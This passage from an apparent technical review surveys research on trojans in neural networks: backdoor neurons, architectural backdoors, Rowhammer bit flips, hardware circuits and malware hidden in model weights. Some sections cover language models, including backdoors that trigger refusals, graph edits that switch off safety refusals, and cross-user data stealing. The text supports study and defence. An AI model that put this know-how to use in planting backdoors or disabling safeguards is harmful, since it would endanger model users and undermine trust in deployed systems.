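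The combined network's confidence scores can change even when its accuracy does not. Tang and colleagues added the number τ, set to 0.1, to keep these scores believable, but their formula cannot do this with 1,000 classes. Even if the original network is certain, its top class enters the softmax with a value below 5 and the other 999 classes with 0, so the final confidence stays below 13%. A buyer who looked at the scores would notice. With ten classes, confidence can reach about 94%, which would attract much less attention.

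### A pattern in the sixth binary digit

The trigger patterns can be conspicuous. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), a team led from the University of Kansas, report in *LoneNeuron* that people in a user study picked out 306 of 455 pictures that carried a trigger of this kind. The team's own attack hides the trigger much better.

LoneNeuron adds one neuron after the first convolutional layer. The neuron takes the sixth binary digit after the point from each of 32 of that layer's outputs, and fires only if all 32 digits match a secret pattern. If the pattern is random, a clean picture matches it with probability 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. This is a much stronger reason to expect no accidental triggers than a test on 1,000 pictures.

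The attacker prepares a picture by trying small random pixel changes until the digits match. Pixels in one part of the picture affect only a few of the 32 digits, so the attacker can match them in four groups of eight. Each group takes about 2⁸ = 256 attempts, or roughly 1,000 in total, whereas matching all 32 at once would take far too many. In most of the tests, no pixel value changed by more than 3 out of 255. Many different changes produce the same digits, so the attacker can give every picture its own faint watermark, leaving no common pattern for a defender to find.

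*LoneNeuron* reported 100% success on every image classifier attacked, with clean accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. Success was lower in speech recognition, at 73.9% and 75.4% of the targeted words on two datasets. Unlike PoTrojan, the method involves some training, but only of the added neuron, and an attacker without the original data can use 200 random images. The trigger still depends on precise pixel values, so it is better suited to image files than to objects in front of a camera.

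The whole trojan takes seven lines of code. The team surveyed people who work with neural networks to find out whether users would see those lines. Only 44.6% of machine learning researchers and 21.8% of practitioners said they would inspect the source code of a model from a third party. Among security researchers, 54.8% said they would, but only 35 answered. These figures probably overstate how many people would catch the trojan, since respondents may exaggerate their caution and can miss a trojan even when they read the code.

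### Why one neuron can pass the owner's tests

The PoTrojan paper argued informally that the trojan would rarely be triggered by accident. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, calculated the odds for a similar attack. The network's owner keeps a secret set of M test inputs, and the attack succeeds if one added neuron changes the output for the trigger but not for any of the test inputs.

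The feature extractor turns each picture into n numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The attacker needs to know a distance R from the centre within which all the test pictures lie. The attacker picks a random direction and searches for a picture whose point lies in that direction at a distance δR. The new neuron then outputs

max(0, w·z − b)

where z is a picture's list of features, w·z is their weighted sum, and b is a threshold. Geometrically, the neuron draws a flat boundary just short of the trigger. Any picture on the near side produces exactly zero. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given point, so test pictures rarely lie beyond the boundary.

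If the attacker finds a trigger in exactly the right place, the probability of success is at least

1 − M · c · (1 − γ²δ²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how close the boundary comes to the trigger. The factor c = Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2)) shrinks slowly as n grows. With 2,500 test pictures, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the formula guarantees 98% success for n = 200. For n = 20, the result is far below zero, so the formula gives no guarantee.

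A real search will miss the ideal point slightly. With the same settings and 200 features, Tyukin and colleagues calculate that the guarantee falls to 95.6% if the error is 1% and to 10.5% if it is 5%. Another theorem, which assumes more about how the test pictures are spread out, still guarantees 88.6% for an error of 10%.

Their experiments fit the theory reasonably well. On a CIFAR-10 network, 13 of 20 attacks left the outputs for all 1,000 secret test pictures unchanged, and in the other seven some test pictures activated the neuron. Only about nine of the network's 128 features were non-zero for a typical picture, so the feature space had far fewer than 128 useful dimensions. On handwritten digits, all 20 attacks succeeded when the attacker added a neuron, and 17 of 20 succeeded when the attacker overwrote an existing one. With fewer features, only 10 of 20 attacks with an added neuron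 succeeded, but all 20 did when the trigger was placed twice as far from the centre.

PoTrojan's narrow band never fired by accident on its 1,000 pictures, while the flat boundary used by Tyukin and colleagues sometimes did. But a slightly altered trigger still lies beyond the flat boundary, so their attack tolerates small changes that would stop PoTrojan from firing. Their attack also uses the most common activation function in image networks. They treated pixel values as real numbers and did not test how rounding to limited numerical precision would affect the attack.

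### Trojans that survive training from scratch

All these attacks store their trigger in particular numbers, such as a threshold or a set of weights, so a cautious user could try to avoid them by copying only the code that defines the network and training new weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that this may not be enough, because the trojan can be part of the code.

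The trojan is an added connection from the input picture directly to a late layer of an image classifier. Fixed operations along this connection compute how bright and how dark the pixels are in each three-by-three area, exaggerate the extremes, and multiply the two results. The product is large only where very bright and very dark pixels lie close together, as in a small checkerboard, and it then overwhelms the layer's normal activations. For most other pictures, it is close to zero. Because the connection has no weights, training cannot erase it.

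When the victim used the network directly, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.2% on clean pictures and 10.0%, the level of guessing, on pictures with a checkerboard. The *BadNets* method did equally well. But after the victim reset all the weights and trained on a set of faces, the *BadNets* trojan was gone, while the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance. However, the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the network gives, because nobody can know in advance what the new weights will do with the disturbance. If the trojan fires too often on clean pictures, the network may also learn to cancel it out during training.

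*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea beyond checkerboards. According to Childress and colleagues, only 37% of the professional reviewers in their user study noticed an inserted component.

### Exact matches work better on text

Later attacks on language models reused PoTrojan's stored sum. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor that adds up some of the numbers a model's first layer computes for the start of a prompt and compares the total with a stored constant. The attacker obtains the constant by running the trigger phrase through the model once. An exact comparison is more reliable for a typed phrase than for a photograph, because the phrase consists of the same characters every time.

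This trojan's payload is more serious than a wrong label because it copies data between different users' requests, which servers often process together in a batch. A prompt that begins with the right command can fetch or replace the answer meant for another user. Küchler and colleagues also wrote a checker that can prove a model keeps the requests in a batch separate. It found more than 200 public models that leaked information between requests because of a side effect of how they compress numbers, rather than an attack.

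Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, rebuilt the pulse function from ordinary parts. Language models represent each token as a whole number. For a token z and a trigger token t, the detector computes

sigmoid(100 × (0.5 − |z − t|))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If z equals t, the result is sigmoid(50), which is almost exactly 1. If they differ by even 1, it is sigmoid(−50), almost exactly 0. The code contains no "if" statement that might catch a reviewer's eye.

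The payload used by Briglia and colleagues also resembles PoTrojan's subtraction, but uses averages. To make a model refuse harmless questions, they took its average internal state for 32 prompts that it refuses and subtracted the average for 32 harmless ones. Adding the difference whenever the trigger appeared made Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, refuse every time. The older LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7% of the time, and neither model lost accuracy on clean inputs. The trigger in this test was the word "image", which real users would type often. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need something rarer, such as the Cyrillic letter the team used to test image generators.

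Added structure is also harder to spot in models that handle both pictures and text than in a plain image classifier. Briglia and colleagues point out that these models combine many interacting modules, which makes a backdoor difficult to find by reading the code. Many public models come with their own code that runs on the user's computer when the model is loaded, so an unusual component does not by itself look suspicious.

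An attacker can also skip the source code and edit the exported file. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring did this in *ShadowLogic* (2025) with ONNX, a common format that stores a network as a graph of operations. In two small language models, they inserted operations that switch off refusals when a secret phrase appears. The share of harmful test requests that the models answered rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama 3.2, and responses took only 1.2% longer. A checksum of the weights would not reveal the change, so Schulz and colleagues recommend computing one for the graph as well.

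It is not clear whether anyone has used such a trojan outside research. In a 2025 survey, Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 suspicious issues of all kinds. Some were structures that resembled architectural backdoors, including one in a popular model that plays simulated football. As of the survey, no public analysis had shown that any of these structures could be triggered.

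## How few weights, bits or circuits does an attacker have to alter?

Added neurons and connections can reveal a trojan, so some attackers keep the network's architecture and make as few changes as possible. They can alter a few weights, a few of the bits that store the weights, or a few of the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### Trial and error in one layer

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, attacked a face verification system. The system stores the average features of 100 photographs of each enrolled user. When someone claims to be one of these users, it accepts the claim if the features of a new picture are similar enough to the stored ones. The attacker wants the system to accept their face as that of one particular user. The attacker's face is the trigger, so they don't have to wear or hold anything.

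Dumford and Scheirer assume that the attacker has already broken into the computer and can overwrite the network. A program picks 1% of the weights in the first layer at random and tries different random changes to them. It discards any version that lowers accuracy on other people by 1.5 points or more. It keeps whichever remaining version accepts the attacker most often, then starts again with another random 1%.

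The network was a ResNet-50, whose first layer normally has 9,408 weights, so the program changes about 94 in each round. These changes add up, so the finished network may differ from the original in many more than 94 weights, but all of them are in the first layer, which holds only about 0.04% of the network's weights.

The search often failed. Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of attacker and target, with 300 to 400 versions of the network for each. For 62% of the pairs, no version accepted the attacker more than 15% of the time. For 15% of the pairs, the best version accepted the attacker at least 40% of the time, while accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5 points of the original. A few versions reached a 75% acceptance rate. These rates seem to come from the same pictures that the program used to choose the best version, which would make them a little too high. Still, a 40% chance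 is useful to an intruder who can try an unattended door several times.

Finding the small change took a lot of computation. The program tested each version of the network on about 10,000 pictures, and testing a couple of hundred versions took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors. Dumford and Scheirer say that the attacker needs no access to the training or test data, but they still have to collect thousands of face photographs, including some of the target.

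An attacker who understands the network can edit its weights deliberately instead of relying on the random search. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin changed weights directly to make selected neurons respond strongly to the trigger and to carry that response through the layers to the target class. They reported success rates above 96%. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues consider the method brittle because the edits in each layer determine what the attacker has to do in the next.

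### 84 bits out of 88 million

Dumford and Scheirer's attacker replaces the stored model. An attacker can instead change the copy of the weights that a running network uses in the computer's memory. Costales, Mao and colleagues did this in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), using malicious software that patches the weights. They kept the patches few and small, partly to reduce the risk of a noticeable malfunction.

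In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) designed the Targeted Bit Trojan attack for someone who has no permission to write to the network's memory. It uses Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. The attacker has to know the network's design, its weights and how the computer stores them, and needs a small batch of sample pictures (128 in the main experiments) but no training data.

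The networks in these experiments stored each weight as eight bits, b₇ to b₀, which stand for a whole number of steps of size Δ:

weight = Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

Flipping b₀ moves the weight by one step, while flipping b₇ moves it by 128, so flipping a few well-chosen bits can change the network a great deal.

To choose which bits to flip, the attacker computes the gradient of the error for each weight that leads from the last layer of features to the target class, and selects the weights with the largest gradients in absolute value. As in the NDSS attack, gradient descent then adjusts the colours of a trigger patch until the neurons that feed the selected weights reach high values. The attacker retrains only the selected weights, on a private copy of the network, so that the copy classifies clean pictures correctly and assigns pictures with the patch to the target class.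 The bits to flip are those that differ between the old and new weights in binary.

Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with about 88 million weight bits. Before the attack, the network classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The patch covered just under 10% of each picture.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Flips per million weight bits | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy afterwards |
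|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 0.4 | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| 24 | 84 | 1.0 | 91.9% | 82.3% |
| 48 | 173 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 97 | 413 | 4.7 | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| 188 | 803 | 9.1 | 95.6% | 89.2% |

The paper's abstract reports the result in the second row, 84 bits and 92% success, but omits the loss of almost 10 points in clean accuracy. Changing 413 bits, still only about one in 213,000, reduced that loss to 2.8 points. With 150 weights changed, the success rate ranged from 80.8% to 99.2% depending on which of the ten classes was the target. Moving the patch to another part of the picture helped with the harder classes.

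On another network, a VGG-16, Rakin and colleagues compared their attack, Targeted Bit Trojan, with versions of the two best-known earlier ones. Targeted Bit Trojan changed 150 weights and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The NDSS method changed 5,120 and succeeded 93.7% of the time, and *BadNets* changed all 11 million and succeeded 99.8% of the time. All three reduced clean accuracy from 91.4% to between 86% and 88%. An attacker could therefore change far fewer weights than the NDSS method does and lose very little. Targeted Bit Trojan did much worse on photographs of house numbers, where it cut clean accuracy from 99.6% to 73.9% and succeeded only 73.8% of the time. The NDSS method did about as badly there, while *BadNets* still worked well.

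### From 84 bits to one

Rakin and colleagues chose their bits as if an attacker could flip any bit in memory. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, said such simulations were often unrealistic, and were the first to plant a backdoor by flipping bits on actual hardware. This is difficult because very few memory cells are weak enough to flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, cite a figure of 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

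Computers handle memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. If weak cells are scattered at random, a given page has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a weak cell at one required position, and a 1 in 4 million chance of weak cells at two. The last layer of Rakin and colleagues' network takes up 5,120 bytes, so all 84 bits that their attack flips would have to lie on two or three pages. A real chip is unlikely to have weak cells at all the required positions. Tol and colleagues therefore flipped at most one bit per page and spread the changes over the whole network.

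Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. By their count, earlier attacks of this kind needed roughly ten to a hundred. One of these, *Deep TROJ* (2024), gives each flip a larger effect by changing the computer's record of where the weights are stored, rather than the weights themselves, so that the network reads a different block of weights.

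Li and colleagues' attack, OneFlip, targets networks that store each weight as a 32-bit number with a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction m:

v = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m)

Changing one bit of the exponent can double a weight of 0.75 to 1.5. Changing the highest exponent bit instead would turn the weight into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the network. Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so a weight of 1.5 stands out, but it does little harm to the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

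Targeted Bit Trojan designs the trigger before choosing which bits to flip, while Li and colleagues do the reverse. They look in the last layer for a weight that a single flip would raise to between 1 and 2, and check on 1,024 clean pictures that the flip barely affects accuracy. They then compute a trigger that strongly excites the neuron behind that weight. If the altered weight is 1.5 and the trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, the weight adds 15 to the target class's score, while the neuron's smaller weights to the other classes add less.

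Suitable weights are common. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 789 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer had the right bit pattern, with at least 69 for every class. Across four datasets, OneFlip succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points. It changes one of the ResNet-18's roughly 350 million bits. Li and colleagues also tested the trigger without the flip, a control that many papers omit. The trigger alone sent 14.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the target class, compared with 10% by chance, so the flip accounts for nearly all of the effect.

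*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* also inserted a backdoor by flipping a single bit, but in networks with compressed weights like those Rakin and colleagues attacked. Its method, SoleFlip, succeeded 98.9% of the time on average and did not reduce clean accuracy on average.

One bit is therefore enough in principle, but on a real chip Rowhammer can also flip other weak cells near the intended one, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on a small network, ResNet-20, with memory from three manufacturers. The attack worked well on the chip with the fewest weak cells. On the second chip, its success rate was 83.2% and clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 77.7%. On the third, its success rate was 66.7% and clean accuracy was 64.2%. Results were worse on a larger network, where clean accuracy fell as low as 52.5% on one chip.

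Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, constructs the backdoor by accounting for all the flips that a particular chip will produce. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three chips and kept clean accuracy above 83%, but it needed more flips, between 70 and 434 for the networks with 8-bit weights. An attacker who wants a dependable result may therefore prefer many predictable flips to a single flip with unpredictable side effects.

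Much of ROBBIN's success rate, however, comes from its trigger alone. The trigger is a computed patch that covers about a tenth of the picture. On the chip Roy and colleagues used, this patch made an untouched ResNet-20 misclassify 62% of pictures when its weights were 8-bit and 49% when they were 32-bit. The full attack reached 95% and 90%, so altering the bits added only 33 and 41 percentage points.

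### Circuits that change the answer

An attacker who can alter the chip can leave the weights unchanged. Clements and Lao, whose attacker works inside the chip supply chain, changed what a few neurons output when the network receives a particular picture. The attacker runs this picture through the network up to a chosen layer and calculates how strongly each neuron there influences the class scores. The attacker changes the most influential neuron's output, recalculates, and repeats this until the network gives the wrong answer. The attacker then adds one circuit that recognises the picture from the previous layer's outputs, and another that substitutes the changed values whenever the picture is recognised.

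The experiments used two seven-layer networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on at least 95% of trigger pictures in every setting and did not change the networks' answers to the test pictures. According to the abstract, an attacker could get a specified answer by altering 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of the digit network. But in the detailed results, 0.03% is the figure for causing any wrong answer, and a specific answer needed 0.39%. That layer has 5,880 neurons, so these percentages correspond to about two neurons and 23 neurons.

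Percentages also make the later layers look harder to attack than they are. In the output layer of the digit network, producing a chosen answer required changing 22% of the neurons, which is only about two of the layer's ten.

Clements and Lao simulated these changes in software and only sketched the circuits. The number of altered neurons does not include the circuit that recognises the trigger picture, which may have to compare many values from the previous layer. Amgain and colleagues argue that this comparison would need a lot of circuitry if the trojan had to react to a patch on any picture, because the same patch produces different activations on different pictures.

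*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that requires less knowledge. The attacker knows none of the weights and does not control the software that prepares the network for the chip. A circuit in the memory system uses the pattern of reads and writes to identify the input picture's data, then checks the data for a picture the attacker has chosen. It still detects that picture after some noise or ordinary preprocessing, which would defeat PoTrojan's exact sum. Once triggered, the trojan makes the network less accurate but does not force a chosen answer, which would be hard to do without knowing the weights.

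### Half in the model, half in the chip

In HAMLOCK, the attack by Amgain and colleagues, the model detects the trigger and the chip changes the answer. In the simplest version, the attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero everywhere except where a three-by-three-pixel patch will go. The attacker makes each pixel of the patch as bright as possible where the neuron's weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is negative, which gives the largest sum the neuron can reach. The attacker then shifts the neuron's threshold so that only the patch produces a positive sum.

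A circuit on the chip now needs to monitor only one bit, the sign of that neuron's sum. If the sign indicates that the patch is present, a second circuit adds a large amount to the target class's score. A more cautious version spreads the signal over three neurons in three randomly chosen layers, and the chip reacts only when all three are unusually active. The attacker needs about 100 sample pictures to set this up.

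Amgain and colleagues tested seven combinations of network and dataset, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. On an ordinary computer, the altered models assigned the target class to at most 0.6% of pictures with the patch. On the altered chip, the one-neuron version did so for all of them and the three-neuron version for 93% to 100%. Accuracy on pictures without the patch fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

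The three-neuron trojan adds 100 square micrometres to any chip. That is 0.10% of the area of the compact chip design that Amgain and colleagues used for VGG-16, and less than 0.01% of the much larger one they used for ResNet-18. The trojan raises power consumption by 3.39% in the compact design and 0.01% in the larger one, and the 3.39% increase seems much easier to notice. The abstract includes only the phrase "as low as 0.01%" for these overheads. Amgain and colleagues expect normal variation between chips to hide all these differences, but they estimated them with design software and did not try to detect the trojan in a physical chip.

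The attack applies to specialised chips, such as those in cameras or vehicles, and not to general-purpose graphics processors. The attacker must be able to alter both the chip and the model. A chip manufacturer could do this if a customer sent it a finished model to install.

### Access instead of data

Most of these attacks need little data and not much computing time. On a data-centre graphics processor, OneFlip's preparation took 24 minutes for CIFAR-10, although it took three days for ImageNet. Getting access is harder. Dumford and Scheirer's attacker needs administrator rights on the victim's computer, a bit-flip attacker needs a program running on the same physical machine, and a circuit attacker needs a place in a chip's design or manufacture. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk from their own attack low because it requires such access and because many companies keep their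 weights secret.

A bit-flip attacker also needs up-to-date weights. Li and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network slightly after preparing the attack, and let the attacker try neighbouring bits of the same weights. The average success rate of the prepared attacks fell to about 13%. The best attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who cannot read the new weights would have to find it by trial and error on the running system.

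This access lets the attacker act after the buyer has finished checking the model. A checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, would normally reveal Dumford and Scheirer's changes, because their attacker overwrites the file. But they point out that an intruder with enough control over the computer could redirect the check to a saved copy of the original. A bit-flip attacker doesn't need to do this, because flipping bits in memory makes the model give wrong answers without changing the file on disk or its checksum.

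Inspecting the copy in memory would reveal flipped bits only if the check takes place after the flip. It would not reveal Clements and Lao's trojan, which alters the circuits that use the weights and leaves the weights correct both in the file and in memory. With HAMLOCK, the file may differ from the original, but a buyer who tests it on another computer finds that it classifies triggered pictures correctly.

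Flipped bits disappear when the computer reloads the model from disk, while a trojan in the circuits stays for as long as the chip is in use. After a bit-flip attack, as Roy and colleagues note, an investigator who loads a fresh copy of the model will find a clean network. But the attacker has to start again after each reload.

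## How did SIN2 use a neural network to carry malicious code?

Attackers who alter a network's weights, bits or circuits usually want it to give wrong answers. But an attacker can also use the network to carry a program that acts on the computer, for example by deleting files or stealing passwords. This attack succeeds if the program runs, even if the network still answers every question correctly.

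Geigel (2013) described such an attack in *Neural Network Trojan*, four years before *BadNets*. The attacker trains a network on a compromised dataset so that its weights encode a malicious program as well as the intended task. The attacker also modifies the software around the network so that it treats the network's data as a program when a particular input arrives. According to Jin and colleagues, a sequence of triggers makes the network produce a sequence of outputs, which the software decodes into attack code and stores in the device's memory.

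Geigel built one version from a basic network and another from a network with extra connections for processing sequences. The tests used artificial payloads and an existing program. The network has to reproduce the program from memory, which is demanding because a program with even a few wrong bytes may not run. Jin and colleagues point out that the method is also limited because the network must be part of a larger program that the attacker has prepared.

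### The model file and the software that runs it

*SIN2* (Liu, Wen and Jin, 2018), a four-page paper for the hardware security conference HOST, took up the idea. (Tao Liu, the first author, did not work on "Neural Trojans" or the NDSS attack.) It argued that security research had concentrated on misclassification and neglected attacks on the whole system. A customer who gets a network from an outside supplier receives a model file, which is static data. The customer also needs a runtime, the software that reads the file and does the calculations. SIN2, short for "stealth infection on neural network", exploits the file and the runtime together.

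Liu, Wen and Jin built SIN2 from interchangeable modules and used it to carry out several attacks in a Linux sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted software. In their abstract, they claim that the design can rapidly produce varied trojans that easily evade existing defences, but they do not name the defences or give figures, so the claim is hard to assess.

Two of the inventors gave a fuller description the following year. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A System-level Perspective to Understand the Vulnerability of Deep Learning Systems*, write the attack as a chain of functions:

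κ(φ(ξ(f(x))))

Here f runs the network on an input x, and ξ compares the resulting activations with a stored pattern. In SIN2, these activations come from inside the network. If the activations match the pattern, φ recovers the hidden program from the weights and κ runs it. Only f belongs to an ordinary network, so the attacker has to get the other three functions into the software. In the demonstration, nothing happened on the first batch of inputs, which was ordinary, but the second batch contained the trigger and the hidden program froze the application.

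According to a survey by Jin and colleagues, SIN2 works because networks commonly store each weight in 32 bits but perform almost as well with 16, which leaves the lower bits free for a payload. Wang and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that the attack removes the payload from the infected model after activation, which would leave investigators less evidence.

### How much room is there in the weights?

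Hiding one kind of data inside another is called steganography, and criminals already use it to hide malicious programs in pictures. In *StegoNet*, Tao Liu, Wen and four others (2020) studied how to hide such programs in neural networks, in more detail than SIN2 had. They tested 13 networks and 16 real malicious programs. They presented the combination of malicious programs and neural networks as new and did not cite SIN2.

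The method works because changing the lowest bits of a weight barely changes its value. *EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weight of about −0.011762. Whatever values its lower 16 bits take, the weight stays between −0.011719 and −0.011780, a change of less than 0.4%. Those 16 bits can therefore store part of a picture, a text or a program.

*StegoNet* estimates that each of AlexNet's 61 million weights has 21 spare bits. The total capacity is

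61,000,000 × 21 ÷ 8 ≈ 160 million bytes

or about 152 MB, if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes. A typical malicious program takes up only about 100 KB, so AlexNet could in theory hold around 1,600 of them. One such program would fill the spare bits of about 38,000 weights, or 0.06% of the network.

The estimate of 152 MB may be too high. If an attacker replaced the lowest 21 bits of a weight, only the sign, the exponent and the first two binary digits of the fraction would remain, so the weight could change by almost 25%. *StegoNet* also estimates that GoogLeNet, a smaller classifier, has room for 16 MB without any loss of accuracy. But when Liu and colleagues put a 7 MB program in its low-order bits, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 58.1%. The largest program they tested was under 13 MB, so they never tested AlexNet near its estimated capacity. A 100 KB program, though, is so small that the exact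 capacity hardly matters.

Compressed networks have far less room. MobileNet, which is designed for phones, had only 8 bits per weight in these tests. A program of 0.36 MB in its low-order bits reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 0.2%, about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues therefore tried three other methods:

- Overwriting some weights completely and retraining the others to compensate. MobileNet's accuracy was then 71.2% with the same program, but 0.7% with one of 3.35 MB.
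- Matching pieces of the program to weights that already have similar values. This usually preserved accuracy better than overwriting.
- Matching the program to the signs of the weights. This preserved accuracy wherever the program fitted, but each weight has only one sign bit, so AlexNet could hold at most 7.27 MB.

The same space can also carry data out. As Liu and colleagues recount in their 2019 paper, researchers showed in 2017 that a malicious training program could store a user's private training pictures in the network's weights. Anyone who later obtained the model could recover them. The version that stored the pictures in the weights' low-order bits did not reduce the network's accuracy.

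### The order of the scores as a trigger

StegoNet's trigger is an object in front of a camera, and the attack recognises it from the network's class scores. In the simplest version, the software stores the exact scores for one picture and checks whether they recur. This version has the same weakness as PoTrojan's stored sum. When Liu and colleagues showed a printed chessboard pattern to a camera, the exact scores never matched because the picture was slightly different every time.

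The order of the scores is more stable than their values. Suppose the stored scores for three classes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a new photograph of the same object gives 0.55, 0.13 and 0.32. The first class still scores highest and the second lowest, so the software can check the order instead of the values. Liu and colleagues handled stronger distortions by retraining the output layer on altered copies of the trigger picture, so that it would keep producing the chosen order.

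SIN2 tested these triggers on AlexNet with 1,000 ordinary pictures and 100 chessboard pictures, distorted at 25 levels of strength. It measured reliability with the F1-score, which equals 1 when there are no missed triggers or false alarms and falls as either increases. The retrained version stayed close to 1 at every level. The plain order trigger also started near 1 but fell to about 0.2 between levels 10 and 25, while the exact-score trigger dropped from 0.64 to about 0.1.

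A trigger that activated whenever the network chose a particular class did poorly even with weak distortions, because ordinary pictures of that class also set it off. Accidental activation matters more here than in a misclassification attack, because a program that deletes files at the wrong moment immediately exposes the attack.

### What did the detection tests find?

Liu and colleagues submitted six malicious programs to 37 antivirus engines. Between 62% and 92% of the engines detected each program in its original form, but at most 13.5% did when the programs were hidden in pictures. Hiding them in the low-order bits of a network produced only two alerts in total, which the team considered likely false alarms. They reported this as two alerts in 185 tests, but six programs and 37 engines make 222. The sign method produced no alerts.

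These low rates are not surprising, because antivirus engines mostly look for recognisable code and spreading a program over thousands of weights breaks it up. The choice of network also makes the test less convincing. Liu and colleagues used SqueezeNet, a highly compressed classifier whose accuracy fell below 1% when they put programs of 0.36 MB or more in its low-order bits. One of the six programs was 0.41 MB, so a customer would have rejected that model for its accuracy alone. By the paper's figures, this program was also too large for SqueezeNet's sign bits, which hold only 0.15 MB, and it is unclear how the team could have tested it there.

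Tools for finding hidden data did better. Liu and colleagues rearranged the weights into a greyscale image and applied five detection methods designed for images. These could detect programs hidden in the low-order bits of the weights, though less reliably than programs hidden in real images. When they scattered the program over randomly chosen weights, two of the methods did little better than guessing. None of the five could detect programs hidden in the other three ways.

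A defender can also watch the software while it runs. In a 2019 paper, Liu, Xu and colleagues put a malicious program called Artemis in AlexNet and found that the running time differed from the clean network's by about 0.05 seconds. The number of times the software read the weights also changed. This was a single example, but it suggests that an attack can be easier to notice when the software is running than by inspecting the file.

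Further training is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. The *StegoNet* experiments measured how many bits of a program hidden in AlexNet changed when a user fine-tuned the network:

| Layers fine-tuned | Low-order bits | Overwritten weights | Matched values | Matched signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 8.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected layers | 43.8% | 36.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
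| Whole network | 50.2% | 48.1% | 35.5% | 0% |

Changing 50% of the bits leaves nothing usable, because random bits would match the original half the time. Changing even 8% would ruin most programs. The signs survived because the small changes from fine-tuning rarely turn a positive weight negative. But the sign method also needs a record of which weight holds which bit. *EvilModel 2.0* notes that this record would be huge and calls the method impractical.

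### Weights cannot run themselves

A program stored in a network's weights cannot run until other software recovers it. An ordinary runtime multiplies and adds the weights, and the hidden bits only make the results slightly less precise.

In the *StegoNet* prototype, that software was a softmax function that Liu and colleagues had altered to also check for the trigger and launch the hidden program. They used an insecure method of loading models to get the altered function onto the victim's device. On a small Nvidia computer, the attack deleted user data, ran code from elsewhere and finally made the machine stop responding. The paper calls the infected model "self-contained", but this is only true of a package that includes both the weights and the altered code. The paper also lists known flaws in machine learning software that an attacker might exploit instead, but it doesn't demonstrate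 an attack through any of them.

*EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) assumes that a separate program on the victim's device recovers the malware and runs it, so the attacker must already have some software on the machine. The model can then help an intruder deliver more malware without attracting attention, but it is far from a complete break-in by itself.

In the EvilModel experiments, a 178 MB AlexNet held 36.9 MB of malware, about 21% of the file, and lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The method replaces every weight in selected neurons with a number made of three bytes of malware and a fixed first byte that keeps the number small. The network can tolerate this because many of its neurons are redundant. None of the many virus scanners on VirusTotal raised an alarm.

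The follow-up, *EvilModel 2.0*, used 19 malware samples and ten well-known networks to make 550 infected models, and raised the share to 48.5%. It unfairly compares this with a limit of about 15% for *StegoNet*. The 15% comes from the method that overwrites whole weights, which Liu and colleagues designed for small networks. They estimated that AlexNet's low-order bits could hold 152 MB in a 227 MB model, or 67%. One method in *EvilModel 2.0* replaces the lower half of every weight, which is very similar to the use of spare bits that Jin and colleagues attribute to SIN2.

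Greater capacity is useful when the network is small or the program is unusually large, but it does not help the attacker with the harder problem of getting the program to run.

### Model files that run code when loaded

For years, the most common model format gave attackers an easy way to run code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call almost any Python function. Loading an untrusted model can therefore run an attacker's code before the network processes any input, so the attacker doesn't need a trigger or spare bits in the weights.

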